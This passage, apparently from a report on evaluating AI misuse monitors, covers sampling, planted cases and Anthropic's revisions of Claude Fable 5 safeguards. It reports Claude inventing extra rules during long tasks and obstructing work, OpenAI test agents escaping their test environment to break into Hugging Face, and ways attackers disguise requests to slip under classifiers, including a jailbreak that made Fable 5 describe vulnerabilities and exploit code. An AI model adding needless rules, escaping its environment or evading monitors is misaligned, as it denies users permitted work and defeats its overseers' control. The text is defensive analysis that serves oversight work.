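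Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations removes the bias but gives only a rough upper limit on how many harmful ones were missed. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. By the same arithmetic that sets the minimum size of a calibration set, they can rule out only rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, there could still be 10,000 harmful ones among those not flagged. The operator expects only 100 in all traffic, 20 of them missed.

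Reviewers would have to read 1.5 million conversations and find nothing harmful to show that the monitor misses no more than 20 a day. Even if it misses exactly 20, a sample that large would contain three of them on average, so the review would probably fail to support the claim. The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers. If they overlook 30% of harmful conversations, finding nothing in a sample of 3,000 shows only that the monitor misses no more than about 14,000 a day, instead of 10,000.

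### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the monitor is any good, most of its misses score only a little below the threshold. The operator can review more cases there and correct for the uneven sampling:

estimated misses = sum, over the harmful cases found, of 1 / (the case's chance of selection)

When reviewers read one in 45 conversations from a group, each harmful one they find counts as 45 in the estimated total. The estimate is right on average if every conversation has some chance of being selected and reviewers judge correctly.

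The next table divides a day's unflagged traffic in the running example into three bands and allocates 3,000 reviews among them. The counts of harmful traffic come from the bell-curve model.

| Score, in standard deviations above the benign average | Unflagged conversations | Harmful among them | Reviewed | Each harmful case found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 to 3.09 | 90,000 | 14.6 | 2,000 | 45 |
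| 1.64 to 2.33 | 400,000 | 4.3 | 700 | 571 |
| Below 1.64 | 9.5 million | 1.1 | 300 | 31,667 |

In a month of this sampling, reviewers would read 90,000 conversations and find about ten misses, nearly all from the highest band. Simple random sampling at the same monthly volume would find one miss every five or six months. Ten misses are enough to estimate the number of misses in the highest band to within about a third, and they give the operator real examples for retraining.

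The method works poorly for harmful conversations that the monitor scores very low. Finding one in the lowest band would add nearly 32,000 to that day's estimate. If reviewers read 9,000 conversations from that band in a month and find none harmful, the result is still consistent with about 3,200 harmful ones a day. Conversations from people who have learned to evade the monitor will mostly fall in that band, so this kind of sampling measures evasion poorly, although it measures near misses well.

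A different monitor can pick out some of the low-scoring cases for human review. In its trial on engineering staff, Snowflake had three reasoning models read every run, including those its monitor had cleared, and sent the runs on which they disagreed to people. This finds misses that reviewers could not find from the original score. But nobody reads a run when all three models make the same mistake about it, and models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. To correct for that, people also need to read a random sample of the runs on which the models agree, the way Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring corrects a judge's labels.

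### Planted cases

An operator can also measure detection by sending harmful test cases through the system. Because the operator already knows these cases are harmful, 100 are enough for a useful estimate. If the system catches 80, the true detection rate for cases of that kind is between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. Sending cases through the monitor first tests the monitor and the reviewers together, while putting them directly in the review queue tests only the reviewers.

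Airports already measure what their screeners miss. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When screeners spot one, they learn immediately that it was artificial. Those who miss too many in a month must take further training.

Planted cases have to look like ordinary work. Evans and colleagues invented names, dates of birth and patient records for their mammograms, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal final report. No radiologist reported recognising a test case before then. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for regular audits. An AI service would have to give its test accounts plausible histories and make sure that detecting one doesn't lead to a police report.

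The rate measured with planted cases will probably be too high, because the people who write the tests know the same attacks as those who built the monitor and can't plant a method nobody has thought of. Planted cases can also change the reviewer performance they are meant to measure. In the running example, adding 100 planted cases would raise the harmful share of the queue from 0.8% to 1.8% if the monitor flagged them all. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would then get better at finding whatever resembles the tests. That improvement is useful, but an operator who plants mostly ransomware shouldn't apply the measured rate to fraud.

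### Outside reports and incident reviews

Victims, customers and other companies sometimes discover misuse independently of the monitor. When they report it, the operator can check how many of those cases the monitor had already flagged. If outsiders report ten harmful cases and the monitor had flagged eight, the estimated detection rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from 44% to 97%.

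This estimate is fair only if a case's chance of being reported is unrelated to its chance of being flagged. Noisy attacks probably attract both flags and complaints, which makes the monitor look better than it is. When someone gets help planning a poisoning, there is no victim at that point who could complain to the service. Reports can also arrive long after the event, so the operator can use them only if it has kept the old scores.

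An outsider can learn of an attack by AI agents before their operator does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI investigated and then asked for the credentials involved to be revoked. OpenAI learned that they already had been, and that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

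Reviewing an incident afterwards can establish what the monitoring did and when. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reach the open internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A count of alerts would include 27 June as a detection, although the Hugging Face break-in came weeks later. An incident review should therefore record separately when a monitor flagged the activity, when a person read the flag and when somebody stopped the run.

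OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on a set of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged them, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards used in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Such a test can find gaps in coverage, but it gives a weak estimate of the detection rate because the runs come from one incident that was already known. It also doesn't measure how many harmless runs the system would have flagged, which OpenAI would need to know before letting the system stop work automatically.

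After the incident, OpenAI said that staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, according to CyberScoop. An agent would therefore stop if nobody reviewed its flag. Slow review would then delay researchers' work, which gives the company a reason to assign enough reviewers, but also a reason to raise the threshold for flagging.

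## Revising a threshold in service: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, improving the detector or narrowing the definition of what it should flag. All three reduce the number of flags, but they affect misuse differently. A higher threshold lets more misuse through, a better detector doesn't have to, and a narrower definition permits some requests that used to count as misuse. Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 models at least five times between June and November 2026 and described the changes publicly, so outsiders can try to work out which of these methods it used.

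### A wide safety margin at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted organisations. When a classifier flagged a cybersecurity or biology request to Fable 5, the service sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

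Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which defenders also do. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and in biology the safeguards blocked almost all requests.

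A safety margin amounts to a low threshold, and it gives some protection against disguised requests. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.09 standard deviations raises detection from 80% to 97%, but it also raises false alarms from 10,000 to 183,000 a day. If attackers then find a disguise that lowers their scores by one standard deviation, detection falls back to 80%, whereas it would fall to 44% without the margin.

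The share of Fable 5's fallbacks that were mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. If 5% of conversations in the running example fell back, at most one fallback in 5,000 would involve a harmful user, so nearly all would be mistakes if a mistake means flagging a harmless user. But Anthropic's classifiers detect risky subject matter, so under Anthropic's rules it is correct to flag a virologist's honest question.

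Users complained about the safeguards from the start. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

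Anthropic argues that building narrower biology safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that biological misuse could be catastrophic. Both points are reasonable under the cost rule, since a fallback disrupts an innocent user less than a refusal does. They justify a low threshold in general but don't show that Anthropic chose the right one.

### Hidden safeguards and visible ones

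Fable 5 also launched with restrictions on language-model research, meant to stop competitors from using it to build rival systems. These restrictions could change Claude's answers with no notice to the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible cyber and biology filters quite sensitive but defensible, and called the language-model restrictions the damaging part of the launch.

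Anthropic withdrew the hidden restrictions on 10 June, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), and said it would instead notify users when it blocked or redirected a request. This changed what happens after a request is flagged, but it doesn't show whether the threshold, the detector or the definition changed too.

Visible safeguards can require a lower threshold, because a competitor who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears. If rewording lowers harmful scores by half a standard deviation, the operator in the running example has to lower its threshold by the same amount to keep detecting 80% of misuse, which raises false alarms from 10,000 to 48,000 a day.

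Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so a hidden safeguard can appear more precise than it is. A researcher may also record a deliberately weakened answer as a genuine result.

Users also remained suspicious after the safeguards ended, and in November they again complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and admitted that hiding the June restrictions had been a mistake. He attributed some of the new complaints to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. The explanation is plausible, but Infobae reports no count of affected conversations, and users can't easily distinguish a hidden intervention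 from an ordinary bad answer.

### A new cyber classifier after a bypass

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

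Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Lowering the old classifier's threshold would also have produced more detections and more false alarms. Anthropic gave no figure for the added false alarms, so an outsider can't tell how much better the new classifier was than the old one with a lower threshold.

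The 99% is a detection rate for one known technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 63% figure overstates the danger here, because Anthropic expected the answers that got through to lack the detail an attacker would need, and so many blocked attempts from one account would be easy to notice.

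By Anthropic's account, the bypass did little direct harm. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same exploit demonstration. Yet the bypass led to the service being unavailable for nearly three weeks. For an operator in that position, the consequences of a miss include the response of regulators, which may justify accepting more false alarms than the direct harm alone would.

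### Fewer biology fallbacks

The next large revision was meant to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

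Anthropic began by rewriting the classifier's list of rules, or constitution, to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. (Dual-use work can serve either good or harmful ends.)

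The detector was retrained under new rules about what to flag. Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving, which shrinks the safety margin. A retrained classifier may put its scores on a different scale, so the two versions can be compared only by their false positive and detection rates on the same cases, not by their threshold values.

An 85% cut in biology fallbacks doesn't mean that every user sees 85% fewer interruptions. If other fallbacks stay the same,

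cut in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of fallbacks before the change

If biology caused 60% of fallbacks in a consumer app and 10% on a platform for programmers, total fallbacks would fall by 51% in the app but only 8.5% on the platform, so a programmer could reasonably report no improvement.

### Permitting what used to be blocked

Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, came with new cybersecurity rules. Users could now ask it to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because of this change.

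The rest of the reduction depends on how many of the old interventions concerned vulnerability searches. If they made up 40 of every 100 and all of them disappeared, other interventions fell from 60 to 40, a drop of a third. If they made up 55, the others fell from 45 to 40, or only 11%. Anthropic doesn't publish this share, so readers can't use the 60% figure to measure an improvement in the detector.

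Elsewhere in the announcement, the company describes the same 60% as a reduction in false positives. False positives and total interventions would both fall by 60% only if nearly every intervention had been a false positive, or if correct flags had fallen at the same rate. Similarly, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks in August, but the September announcement applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

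Changing what counts as a bypass also makes old tests misleading. In June, Anthropic counted getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities as a bypass of its safeguards. A test set from that month would count some answers that Fable 5.1 is allowed to give as misses. An operator that changes the definition has to relabel its test cases and score the old and new versions against both sets of labels.

Retuning the classifiers also makes the model harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that scores obtained with the classifiers on describe a system that Anthropic can change at any time. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 got a zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, whereas another Claude model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the gain may therefore come from how interventions were handled.

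Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If these two subjects accounted for all the blocks, cybersecurity's share c under Fable 5.1 must satisfy

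0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55

so c is about 75%. If each percentage is rounded to the nearest five points, however, the share could be anywhere from half to nearly all.

If the reductions applied to the same traffic, biology fallbacks would be about 91% below their level at launch. Anthropic says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. A better detector could reduce fallbacks without making the safeguards less robust, but the published counts aren't enough to confirm this.

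### The missing detection rate

Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful requests got through before and after these changes, and the reduction in fallbacks alone doesn't show whether that number rose. Suppose the biology classifier at launch had a d′ of 3 and flagged 90% of harmless biology questions, and the August update cut this by 85%, to 13.5%. If Anthropic had done this only by raising the threshold, the share of harmful requests missed would have risen from about 0.001% to 2.9%. The new classifier would need a d′ of about 5.4 to make the same cut without missing more harmful requests.

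Anthropic's August check seems to have included harmful cases, but "generally" could mean a detection rate of 99% or 90%. The company also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cyber safeguards from before and after the June change and found both extraordinarily strong. This is useful outside evidence, but without numbers nobody else can compare the versions.

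Anthropic has come closest to publishing a pair of error rates for a separate monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review and whether it refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

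At a 1% false positive rate on Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both monitors miss. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of all misuse and self-assessment flags 78% of that, self-assessment catches at least 62% of all misuse, and up to 82% if it also catches everything the stronger classifier misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, so the two monitors don't miss exactly the same misuse.

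Publishing an overall detection rate for each broad subject reveals little about how to evade the monitor, though detailed results by technique could help attackers. Misses also differ in severity. Anthropic's proposed framework scores jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how easily it leads to an attack and how easily others can find it. Reporting detection rates by severity would keep many trivial cases from hiding a failure on dangerous ones.

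### Different thresholds for verified users

Some of the people Fable's safeguards interrupt most are professionals with good reasons for their requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let them apply for models with fewer restrictions. In October the company divided the cyber programme into three levels of access with "reduced blocking classifiers" (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). By November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through both programmes.

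These arrangements act like separate thresholds, although Anthropic doesn't explain to what extent they work by raising the threshold or by permitting whole categories of request. The cost rule supports a higher threshold for a group where misuse is rarer or false alarms do more damage. For example, a security tester may lose a day's work to a block that would take only a minute from a student.

Suppose security professionals' benign conversations score two standard deviations higher than other people's, while harmful conversations score the same in both groups. The running example's threshold of 2.55, which treats one miss as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms, would flag 29% of the professionals' benign conversations. If misuse is ten times rarer among them than among the public, the same weighting puts their threshold at 5.35. That flags 0.04% of their benign conversations, but it detects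 only 8% of misuse by these verified users, compared with 92% among the public at 2.55. Most of the protection in this group must come from the vetting and from checks on what accounts do over time.

Misuse may not be rarer among vetted users, because attackers have a reason to apply. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the vetting rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. About one in 18,000 admitted accounts is then malicious. If one in 100,000 accounts among the general public is malicious, the verified group is more than five times as risky. The professionals' work could still justify a higher threshold for the group despite this added risk.

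A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its higher threshold. The operator can limit this risk by tying access to particular projects or devices and restoring the ordinary threshold when the account's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes 30 days of data retention as the default for Mythos models. Eligible cyber customers who already have zero data retention may keep it until Anthropic's system for customer-held data is available to them. Until then, investigators may have the least evidence about some of the accounts with reduced blocking.

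When safeguards differ between groups of users, operators need to check them regularly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. An operator can avoid such gaps by giving each exemption an expiry date and regularly sending test cases through every level of access.

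Vetting can also reject honest applicants. A small security firm may be refused access because it lacks the right paperwork, while a larger competitor is admitted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how vetting programmes give AI companies a say in which defenders can use the strongest tools. A fair programme would therefore measure how many honest applicants it rejects and offer them an appeal.

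### Changing a live threshold

Before changing a live threshold, the operator should record whether it is also changing the detector or the definition of what should be flagged, and set limits on the false positive and false negative rates. It should then test the old and new versions on the same fixed sets of benign and harmful cases, including cases from the groups the change will affect most.

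Next, the new version scores live traffic without acting on it, as in Anthropic's shadow run for Constitutional Classifiers++. A shadow run measures the change in flags precisely, but it measures missed harmful cases poorly. Raising the threshold in the running example from 2.55 to 3.09 removes about 43,600 false alarms and 12 correct flags a day. If reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations that would lose their flags, they would most likely find no harmful ones. Running 1,000 known harmful cases through both versions would reveal the loss, because the old version should catch about 920 and the new one about 800.

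A shadow run also can't show how people or agents respond to the new decisions. To find out, the operator can release the change to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then everyone. The operator should assign whole accounts to a version, and keep linked accounts together, so that repeated requests all go through the same one. After a full release, the threshold change in the example would let through 12 extra harmful conversations a day. At 1%, it would let through about one every eight days, which is too few to measure, so the operator has to keep sending planted cases through both versions. When the change is a stricter threshold to stop an attack already under way, it makes sense to release it to everyone at once and reduce the false alarms afterwards.

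The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a detection rate on planted cases below an agreed limit or more flags than reviewers can read. The operator must also keep the old classifier, its threshold and the matching version of the monitored model ready to use, because restoring the threshold alone may not work if the model has changed. A rollback can't take back answers that harmful users have already received, so the operator should keep a more lenient threshold at each stage for longer than a stricter one.

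After the release, the operator should publish the false positive rate and the detection rate for the old and new versions, measured on the same cases, along with the sample sizes, the dates, the unit of alarm and the definition of harm. For the September change to Fable, the operator would give both rates twice, once with vulnerability searches counted as restricted and once with them counted as permitted. Comparing the two versions under one fixed definition would show how much of the 60% reduction came from better detection and whether the new version let more misuse through.
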